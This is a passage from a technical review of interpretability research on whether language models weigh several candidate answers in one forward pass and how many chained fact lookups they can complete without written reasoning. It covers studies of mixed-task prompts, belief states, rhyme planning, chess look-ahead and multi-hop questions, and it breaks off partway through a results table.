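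The J-lens readout changed at about the same depth. An unmixed country's name appeared among the top words after a few layers, but with an even mixture, neither name appeared until about 38% of the way through the model, when one of them did. The measurement along the line doesn't use the J-lens, so the switch isn't an artefact of that method.

This is strong evidence that the model doesn't carry the two countries forward as equals, though information about the losing country could survive in directions that the line doesn't capture. The experiment also makes it hard for the model to keep both countries, because the embeddings have no tags and the sentence has room for only one country. A model that has learned to resolve ambiguous words would probably pick one. A useful follow-up would be to ask for the capital of the blended country and see whether both capitals get substantial probability.

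Training probably explains much of the difference from DataMUX. The DataMUX model had to recover every input to reduce its errors, whereas an ordinary language model is trained on normal text, which never has two words in the same position.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

A prompt can also be ambiguous without any change to the embeddings. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used prompts with worked examples of several tasks in random order, followed by one new input. For example, a prompt might contain additions with some sums written in digits and others in English, French or Spanish, then end with "91 + 83 →" and no indication of which format to use.

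On this prompt, Llama-3 70B gave a probability of 0.52 to the sum in digits, and 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22 to the sum in each of the three languages. Together, the four correct answers made up about 98% of the probability.

Xiong and colleagues tested Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B, all from 2024 or earlier, on four sets of tasks:

- adding two numbers and giving the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish
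- giving a country's capital, giving its continent, or writing its name in capital letters
- copying the first of two numbers, copying the second, or adding them
- giving the first or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case

Each set had 100 prompts, and each prompt contained 20 examples of every task. In all four sets, every model assigned a median probability well above zero to the correct answers for at least two tasks.

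The models rarely divided the probability evenly, even though the examples were balanced. Llama-3 gave more probability to sums in digits, and Qwen-1.5 gave more to sums in English. GPT-3.5 showed no strong bias between those two, but it gave much more probability to capitals than to continents. On the letter tasks, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter and a lot to wrong answers. They gave wrong answers very little probability on the copying and adding tasks.

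A model can behave this way even if it was never trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters on eight tasks, each of which was to pick out the character at a different position in an eight-character string. Every training prompt contained examples of only one task. They tested the model on prompts that mixed examples for the second and sixth characters. When the examples were split evenly, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5, and when the proportions changed, the probabilities changed with them. A model trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 behaved similarly.

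When a prompt gives examples of a task, a vector in the model's middle layers comes to represent that task, and researchers can copy this task vector into a run without examples to make the model perform the task. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that roughly matched the proportions of examples. Xiong and colleagues also averaged two task vectors and inserted the result. The model then assigned probability to both tasks' answers, although it assigned more to irrelevant outputs than it did with real mixed prompts. Blending task vectors is therefore enough to produce several answers, but it doesn't account for the whole effect of mixed prompts.

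With the countries, by contrast, the model settled on one. The experiments used different models and inserted the blends at different depths, so they don't show that operations are easier to blend than the things they apply to. That is still plausible, because text often leaves open what will come next, while a word that has already appeared usually has one meaning.

Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a two-digit number and examples of six tasks: copy it, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it or square it. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among each model's six most probable outputs. Larger models generally had more of them, and their probabilities for the answers were closer to each task's share of the examples in the prompt. The largest model tested is far smaller than current frontier models.

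### Is the model just unsure which task to do?

A sceptic could say that none of this involves doing several tasks. The model doesn't know which kind of example comes next, so it hedges, just as it does after "My favourite colour is". Xiong and colleagues describe the effect in much the same terms, with the approximation

P(output) ≈ Σ P(output | task) · P(task),

where every probability also depends on the prompt and the sum runs over the possible tasks. The second factor is simply uncertainty about the task.

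This seems to describe the output of ordinary language models correctly. But a model can hedge between correct answers only if it has computed them. The pass itself involves no randomness, because the software picks a token only after the model has produced its probabilities. So if one pass gives a probability of 0.52 to the sum in digits and 0.22 to the sum in one of the languages, the model can't have chosen a task at random and worked only on that one. Some computation in that pass must have favoured each answer over the many wrong ones in the same format. The model's uncertainty explains why it would produce several answers, which it does by computing them in parallel.

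The small model trained on one task at a time is harder to explain as rational uncertainty. Suppose it had learned that each prompt contains one task and that each example has a 1% chance of being a mistake. After 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, the odds in favour of the first would be about 100 million to one, so the model should give the second task's answer almost no probability. Instead, its probabilities changed gradually with the mix of examples. The model seems to be doing something closer to averaging the tasks than to deciding which one is correct.

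A better objection is that the computations are not very separate. A model can work out 91 + 83 once and then express the result in four ways. The first token of the English answer might be "one", which is right for any sum from 100 to 199, so the probability of that token alone would be weak evidence that the model had found 174. The country tasks are more convincing because a capital and a continent are different facts about the same input, as are a number's double and its square. But each of these takes only a step or two, and a model may have memorised the squares of all two-digit numbers.

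The several answers are also hard to use. A program with access to the model's probabilities can read more than one answer from a single pass, but a chatbot user sees only the token that the software picks. The next pass usually continues with the task that token belongs to, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. They mention Superposed Decoding as a possible way around this. It would keep several answers going, but its n-gram tables would have to match each token to the right answer, and counts of common phrases are little help in deciding which digits belong to which sum.

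## Do models keep several candidate answers alive before choosing?

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store ..." should end with "Mary". In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a stripped-down version of this task. The input is two names, then one of them again, then a marker, and the model has to output the name that appeared only once. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". The task used six names, and the models had attention heads but no MLPs.

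A model with one layer and one head failed. It copied both names to the last position and gave each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the layer and the same number of parameters, the model was always right. The first head attends to the first two names and writes roughly their sum. The second attends to the final name and to the name that appeared only once, and it writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. The layer adds the two outputs:

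(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 · Mary.

The two heads run in parallel. Their roles aren't fully separate, as Adhikari admits, because the second head's output also points partly toward the sum.

This circuit compares two candidates without keeping both. The first head's output contains both names, but after the layer adds the second head's output, the residual stream contains mostly "Mary". The failed model ends the pass with two candidates because it never identified the repeated name. An even split of probability can therefore come from a model that has done less work.

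### Beliefs about a hidden state

Often the text so far doesn't contain enough information for a model to settle on one candidate. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this with hidden Markov models. These are simple random processes that move between states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

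One of their examples has three states and produces strings of the form 0 1 R 0 1 R, where R is a random digit, 0 or 1. We can name the states Zero, One and Random after the digit that comes next. Before the first digit, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 1. One always emits a 1 and Random emits a 1 half the time, so One is twice as likely to have produced it. The process then moves to the next state, so it is now in Random with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. If the second digit is 0, Random and Zero are equally likely to have produced it (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1). After another move, the process is in Zero or One with probability 1/2 each.

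Each of these distributions is a belief state. Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The belief-state geometry is the pattern formed by all the points that an observer can reach. In general, if η is the current list of probabilities and T is the table of chances of emitting the observed token while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

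η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

Belief states contain more than a prediction of the next token. At the start, after "01" and after "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the output probabilities alone don't distinguish these situations. But after "01" the process is certainly in Random, whereas after "10" it is in Zero or One and the next digit will reveal which.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and looked for the predicted patterns in the residual stream. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal. Using linear regression, they found that fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the model's 64-dimensional vectors. When they shuffled which belief went with which vector, the pattern collapsed to a point. However, in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a linear probe can't show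 which of the two the model represents.

A second process gives better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's vectors matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but the R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The model therefore kept distinctions that its next prediction didn't need. Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined the vectors from all the layers. This evidence comes from decoding, and they say they didn't test whether the model actually updates its beliefs this way. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), proposes an algorithm that attention could use to make these updates.

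More recently, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer the process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. These figures are somewhat inflated, because for most types of process the probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences where each letter was independent or depended only on the one before.

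Balcells and colleagues also replaced the model's belief with a different one at the last ten positions. In the last third of the layers, this moved the output toward the prediction that the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief didn't. So the belief, or something closely tied to it, affects the output. But a belief also determines the next-token probabilities, and the intervention may have worked through those alone. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

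Two other results from 2026 rest on decoding alone. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned to predict two processes that influence each other, and a probe on its last layer recovered a separate belief about each, with an R² of at least 0.992. For two processes with ten states each, separate beliefs need only 20 numbers, while a joint belief needs 100. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used more realistic data, generated by a language model that was steered by a hidden variable with eight states. A second model trained on this text tracked the eight probabilities, though more noisily than an ideal observer. Its R² was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control model trained on the same eight states, so most of the signal probably came from recognising the current state rather than from learning how one state leads to the next.

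Tracking a belief takes some work for every candidate, since each new token changes every state's probability. But one matrix multiplication can apply the same short step to all of them, so keeping a probability for each of eight states is very different from following eight lines of reasoning.

### Two readings of one sentence

"After the politician signed the bill" can continue in two ways. A comma should follow if the bill is what the politician signed, but the next word could be "was" if "the bill" is the subject of the next clause. Linguists call a sentence like this a garden-path sentence if it first leads readers to the wrong reading.

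In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how Pythia-70m, a small 2023 model with 70 million parameters, handles temporarily ambiguous sentences. They point out that some probability on both the comma and "was" doesn't show that the model represents both readings. To check, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's vectors into thousands of features, few of which are active at a time. Some of the features they found respond to grammatical objects and others to subjects.

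In the model's upper layers, ambiguous sentences activated features for both readings. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, so at least some sentences must have activated both groups at once. A separate probe for grammatical structure also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probe worked badly. In the blend of two countries, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually settled on one before the middle layers.

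The features also affect the output. When Hanna and Mueller turned off the object features at "bill", turned up the subject features and adjusted the features for clause endings, the model's preference switched from the comma to "was". Doing the same to random features had no effect. However, they set the subject features to 2.0, while the features' average natural activation was between 0.27 and 0.41. The experiment therefore shows that the features can control the choice, but not that the weaker reading affects the choice at its normal strength.

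Some evidence suggests that models keep several candidate answers before choosing one. Hanna and Mueller estimated the effect of switching off each feature separately, and on ambiguous sentences they found features with sizeable effects in favour of each reading. The estimates are approximate, and the features they selected reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

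Neither reading seems to have much effect after that. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from 2024, answered questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" about the sentence "The boy fed the chicken smiled." It got 71% to 83% right, depending on the type of sentence. But the features it used to answer had almost no overlap with those that had distinguished the readings, and changing the earlier features barely affected its accuracy. Hanna and Mueller conclude that these models represent ambiguity, but leave open whether they represent the two readings as mutually exclusive.

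### Rhymes chosen in advance

In a rhyming poem, it helps to have candidates for a line's last word before writing the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the sound of "it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features.

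To test whether these features matter, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the newline. So the planned words affect the ending, but because the test suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" together, it can't show what the runner-up contributes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and they say either their tools missed the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

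*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a similar intervention that swaps a planned "fight" for "light". As in the spider and ant experiment, the swap gives "light" whatever strength "fight" had, even if "light" had none before. This kind of experiment can show that a planned word affects the text, but it isn't evidence that the model already represented "light" as a candidate.

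Work on open models suggests that decoding a rhyme is much easier than showing that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that vector. Around layer 30 of that model, the source of the effect on the rhyme moved from the earlier rhyme word to the line break.

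*What's the plan?* (2026) concludes more broadly that implicit planning is universal and starts in models with about 1 billion parameters. Its evidence is that steering (adding a chosen vector to the model's activations) changes the rhyme the model produces. The two results may be compatible, because steering shows that later layers respond to rhyme information an experimenter adds, while patching tests whether the model's rhyme depends on information that was already there.

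A model can also represent a rhyme without representing specific words. *What's the plan?* gives "-ight" as an example of a rhyme that steering can change. A single feature for that sound leaves "light", "fight" and "night" all possible, but the model may not have evaluated whether any of them would make a sensible line.

### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, unlike in poetry, the consequences of a choice are clear. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The full engine searches through possible moves, but the paper uses the network alone, which takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move in one pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate token position for each of the 64 squares.

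They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, the vector at h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the vector at one square into the original run. Across the puzzles, doing this at the target square of the third move (White's second) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

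Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, cutting this connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. They modelled a probe on this head and trained it to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. These results are strong evidence that the network uses a later move to choose the present one. But they concern one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares lines.

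Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this using 609 positions, each with two roughly equally good lines of play, A and B. The network gave each line's first move a probability of about 1/2. Disrupting the square of B's first move made the network favour A, which is unsurprising because that square directly affects B's score. But disrupting the square of B's third move often made it favour A as well, and disrupting the square of A's third move often made it favour B. So the later moves of both lines affected the choice between them. The attention head that carries information back from later moves also seemed to treat each line separately.

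This experiment is the best evidence among these studies that a network can use the consequences of two options in a single pass, though Cruz acknowledges that the network might be doing sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning. The two lines had four different target squares between them, so the network could keep them separate by using different token positions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one vector can carry both lines.

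A network can also look ahead along a line of moves and then choose something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to Leela and found 8,648 difficult puzzles where the correct move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. In many of them, the network ranked a quiet move above a winning sacrifice. It still showed signs of look-ahead. In one position with a forced checkmate, it gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the connection from the third move of the checkmating line to the first lowered this to 1.0%.

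Later layers tend to favour safer moves, and this preference seems to override the winning line. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They tested look-ahead only along the winning line, so the network may have picked the quiet move because of a general preference for safe moves, without computing what would follow.

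### Storing options and working out consequences

Output probabilities are a poor guide to how much a model has worked out. The one-head transformer gave a 50% probability to each of two names it hadn't compared. Leela gave 5.8% to a move whose winning continuation it had apparently found. In the 0 1 R process, an even split can mean either that the next digit is random or that the observer doesn't know which of two predictable states comes next. Researchers have to look at what happened before the output to find out whether a model reasoned about two options.

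Researchers also have to distinguish between storing several options and comparing their consequences, because storing them takes much less computation. To store two options, a model needs two directions in a vector and a strength for each. To compare their consequences, it has to work out what follows from each option, keep the two sets of results apart, and bring them together before the last layer. If working out the consequences takes three dependent steps, the same three layers can process both options, but they have to do twice as much computation. The number of possibilities also grows quickly when each step allows several choices. With 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 27,000 ways to play the next three moves. A network with 15 layers can't plausibly examine them all, so it presumably follows only a few promising lines.

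Keeping the results apart may be the harder part for a language model. In Leela, this is easier because moves to different squares have different token positions. "Rabbit" and "habit" were at the same newline token, where facts about one could easily get attached to the other. The model may not need to work out either line in advance, though, because it can pick a word that rhymes and then fit the rest of the line to it over the following passes. Models that reason in continuous thoughts have a similar problem if they follow competing paths, since they have to keep those paths apart over several passes.

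Cruz's experiment suggests a way to test this in a language model. The prompt would offer two options and state a few facts about where each leads, with the facts about the second option several steps removed from the choice. The researcher would find a vector that represents both options, then change only an intermediate result about the second option and check whether the model becomes more likely to choose the first. The experiments on rhymes and ambiguous sentences changed the options themselves. They showed that a model represents the options and that the options affect its next words, but not that the model had worked out what would follow from either one.

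## How many chained steps fit into one pass?

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to make two lookups, or hops. The first finds John Lennon, and the second finds Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, a name the model needs but that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model answers immediately, both hops have to fit into one pass, and the second can't start until the first has finished.

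In the simplest account, the layers at "Imagine" retrieve facts about the song, and by some middle layer the vector at that position represents Lennon. Higher layers then use that vector to look up his spouse, either at the same position or at the end of the question, after attention has moved the name there. In the last layers, "Yoko" gets the highest score.

This works only if the model stores the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Suppose it recalls performers in layer 20 and spouses in layer 10. By the time Lennon's name becomes available, layer 10 has already run, so the model fails, even though it can answer each half of the question separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if models spread their facts evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. A model could do better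 by storing some facts in several layers.

### Early results and shortcuts

Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often models fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. They called this rate the compositionality gap and found that it was sizeable in several models. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) gave mixed results, and performance depended heavily on the subject of the question.

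Later in 2024, Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. They found that models often identified the bridge entity, but later layers then failed to use it. When they copied vectors from higher layers back into lower ones, a method they called back-patching, models answered more questions correctly. This is the expected result if the model tends to identify Lennon only after the layers that could have used his name.

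A correct answer doesn't show that a model made both hops, though. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a lot of text mentions Johansson and the United States together, so the model could link the two without working out the year. It could also ignore Johansson and guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

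In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked an existing benchmark about celebrities against a public training corpus. For 85% of the benchmark's questions, the subject and the answer appeared together at least once in the corpus. They then built 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they also excluded questions it still answered correctly without the subject's name, since it was probably guessing.

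The study tested 41 models and counted only the questions where a model knew both facts. Without written reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% of them and GPT-4o 7.6%, the two highest scores. With written reasoning, GPT-4o answered 92.8%. On a similar set of questions without the controls against shortcuts, models scored about three times as high on average, so shortcuts had probably produced much of the apparent success in earlier studies.

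Accuracy varied widely with the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered 83% and 85% of the questions correctly, but when it was a year, they answered only 7% and 6% correctly. The overall scores are low mainly because about 96% of the questions had a year as the bridge. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together. They also found that the internal vectors of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, represented the bridge entity more often when it was a country, so many of the failures with years may happen at the first hop.

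### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers rarely have access to a commercial model's training data, so they can't be sure they have removed every shortcut. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They created 693 such chains and wrote 30 paraphrases of each question. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, which gave the models a chance to learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts.

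They then asked two-hop questions about those 243 chains. The four models, of which GPT-4o was the most capable, had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but all four did no better than chance without written reasoning. The two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, assigned the correct answer no higher probability than an answer taken from a different question.

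The order in which the layers store the facts didn't explain this failure. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the first fact of each chain using only its lower layers, and on the second fact using only the layers above those, but it still performed at about chance. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the training questions, but this didn't carry over to new ones.

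The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a natural one. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it correctly answered about 20% of such questions. It could recall only about 65% of the natural facts, so it correctly answered nearly a third of the questions for which it could recall the natural fact. No text from before the experiment could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the correct answers are strong evidence that the model made both hops.

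### When the ability emerges

It is puzzling that one invented fact works and two do not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch on random facts about made-up entities. The training data contained every fact on its own and two-hop questions that used some of the facts.

The logit lens showed the two hops happening in order. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation (the equivalent of "performer of"). After layer 5, the final answer's probability rose at the position of the second relation ("spouse of").

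After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions, but only if the second fact had been the second hop in another training question. The first fact didn't have to meet this condition. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this happens because the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore never have to learn to look up that fact. For single-fact questions, a fixed linear map could predict the last-layer vector almost perfectly from layer 5, but it did much worse for two-hop questions. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity becomes available around layer 5, after the layers that could look up the second fact.

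This would explain the pattern Balesni and colleagues found. The invented second facts appeared in training only as answers to direct questions. But pretraining text presumably refers to Scala in many indirect ways, so Llama 3 8B had probably already learned to look up facts about it in higher layers.

Zhang and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the upper layers on the missing facts, using the model's internal vectors as inputs instead of words. The other was to make the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that every input went through the same four layers twice. The looped model could look up any fact on the second round that it could look up on the first, and it could answer every type of two-hop question.

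Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used more natural text in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They pretrained small GPT-2 models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. After training on the biographies alone, a model could answer about 97% of questions about single facts and almost none of the two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Models with up to 774 million parameters did no better.

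They then added two-hop statements to the pretraining text for one group of people. In the best of nine formats, this raised accuracy for that group to 76% on questions the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning. Accuracy for everyone else never rose above 2%. On three-hop questions, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for both groups.

The 76% may not be evidence of two hops. The statements that helped left out the friend's name, such as "X's friend was born in May". A model can memorise such a statement as a fact about X, without looking up the friend. Statements that included the friend's name didn't help on their own. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned associations for particular people rather than a general method. Their experiment supports the claim that knowing the separate facts isn't enough more strongly than the claim that exposure teaches models to combine them.

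Facts might be easier to combine when they are in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested this with 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three others were born in the same years, for example "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to give Bob's birth year. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. They scored about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

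Models therefore seem to learn this skill only weakly from a trillion tokens of ordinary text. More training probably helps, since Llama 3 8B is the same size and had some success in the test where Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning to the training data early in pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining can still produce some ability to combine facts. Yang and colleagues examined 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model whose full training data they could search. On 110 questions, the model could recall both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage. In 12 of those cases, it learned the two separate facts first and only later began to answer the two-hop question. The subject and the answer had never appeared together in a training sequence. The success rate is very low,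 but shortcuts can't easily explain the correct answers.

### Changing the bridge entity

If a model works out the bridge entity and then uses it, replacing that entity should change the answer. The most direct test of this in commercial models is the spider and ant swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The swaps worked in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model.

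A swap could fail because the model used a shortcut, because the J-lens direction captured the bridge entity poorly, or because the model didn't know the relevant fact about the replacement, so these figures don't estimate how often the models reason in two hops.

To find out which part of the vector the second hop uses, Gurnee and colleagues also built another representation of each bridge entity without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all bridge entities. They split the resulting vector into a part made of J-lens directions, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder.

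Swapping only the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the J-lens part was kept from changing in response. So the second hop seems to depend mainly on the J-lens part, which is a small part of the vector representing China.

The same swap can also redirect several lookups. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions of this kind about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This resembles the contrast between countries and years that Yang and colleagues found, but the cause may be different. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-lens directions for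 number words may not match the way the model represents small numbers.

Arithmetic allows a test with more than one unspoken step. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, none of the three results (21, 42 and 49) was visible through the J-lens in the first third of the layers. All three then became more prominent together until about 71% of the way through the model, when they separated and 21 reached the top of the readout. 42 reached the top about 8% of the model's depth later. Activation patching showed that the numbers affected the computation at these depths.

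This is good evidence of a chain of three dependent steps in one pass. It also shows that there was little room for more steps, since less than a third of the layers remained when 21 reached the top. But 42 and 49 were becoming more prominent before then, so the model may have computed rough estimates of the later results before it finished the first one.

### Answers that come before the bridge

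To add 36 and 59 on paper, people add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the sum, and the other computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Later layers combine the two results to get 95. Because neither path depends on the other's result, the model needs fewer layers than it would if it carried digits one by one.

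A model can also answer a factual question through parallel paths. Balesni and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues found two-hop circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside circuits that take a shortcut from the question to the answer. Both kinds can contribute to the same output, so the model may reason and use a shortcut at the same time.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem for the idea that models complete one hop after another. They tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops, using Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector from the question into a second prompt, where the model describes what the vector represents. They recorded the earliest layer at which this description mentioned each entity in the chain.

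If the hops happen in order, the first bridge entity should appear before the final answer. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions, counting only questions that the model answered correctly and where both entities were decodable. On average, the bridge entity still appeared first in two-hop questions, at about layer 5 compared with layer 10 for the answer. In four-hop questions, the answer appeared at about layer 4 and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6.

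Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many facts that might be relevant, at several token positions at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. On this view, the probability of an answer is a sum over several routes. Some go through the bridge entities, and others, which Liu and colleagues compare to intuition, go directly from the wording of the question to a likely answer.

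These early answers may matter less than they seem to. Patchscopes can produce fairly random text from early layers, often including common names such as those of countries and cities. Liu and colleagues removed the least relevant outputs to correct for this. The answer still came first in four-hop questions, but one of their filters cut its average lead from 1.4 layers to 0.2. They also didn't use Yang and colleagues' controls for shortcuts, so some of the answers may have been easy to guess.

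They tested whether the early information affects the output by replacing individual vectors with those from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disrupting the subject's position. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, it did much less. So Llama could have a plausible answer in layer 4 and still rely mainly on what it computed about the subject.

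This is compatible with the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, where changing the bridge entity usually changed the answer. But those prompts had only two hops, and early answers were most common in four-hop questions. A model that answers a four-hop question correctly may have made fewer than four lookups in sequence.

### Counting hops in newer models

The earlier questions about Euler's age at death come from a larger set of tests on natural facts. A typical two-hop question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's is 37, so the model has to find the 1937 winner. The facts in each question are unrelated enough that a model is unlikely to have memorised the combination, and always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

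Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions without filler text in the prompt. Adding filler raises these scores. Claude Opus 4 (2025) correctly answered 17% of two-hop questions and 5% of three-hop questions, the latter barely distinguishable from guessing. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are a little less certain than the Claude figures because users can't turn off Gemini's reasoning. The tests instead supplied the start of Gemini's answer and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong.

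Gemini's 46% is still much higher than the 6% or 7% that the best models of 2024 scored when the bridge was a year. The two sets of questions differ, but most of the questions Gemini was given also have a number as the bridge.

Retrieving facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a table of all possible facts for each hop and repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 followed three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time.

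*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* (Subramani, September 2026) informally compares two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 24 prompts with 20 to 50 samples of each. The most useful prompts form a series with the same ending and the same correct answer. The shortest asks for the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that takes more steps to work out. In the table, each lookup counts as one step, and so does counting the letters.

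| Where the question starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
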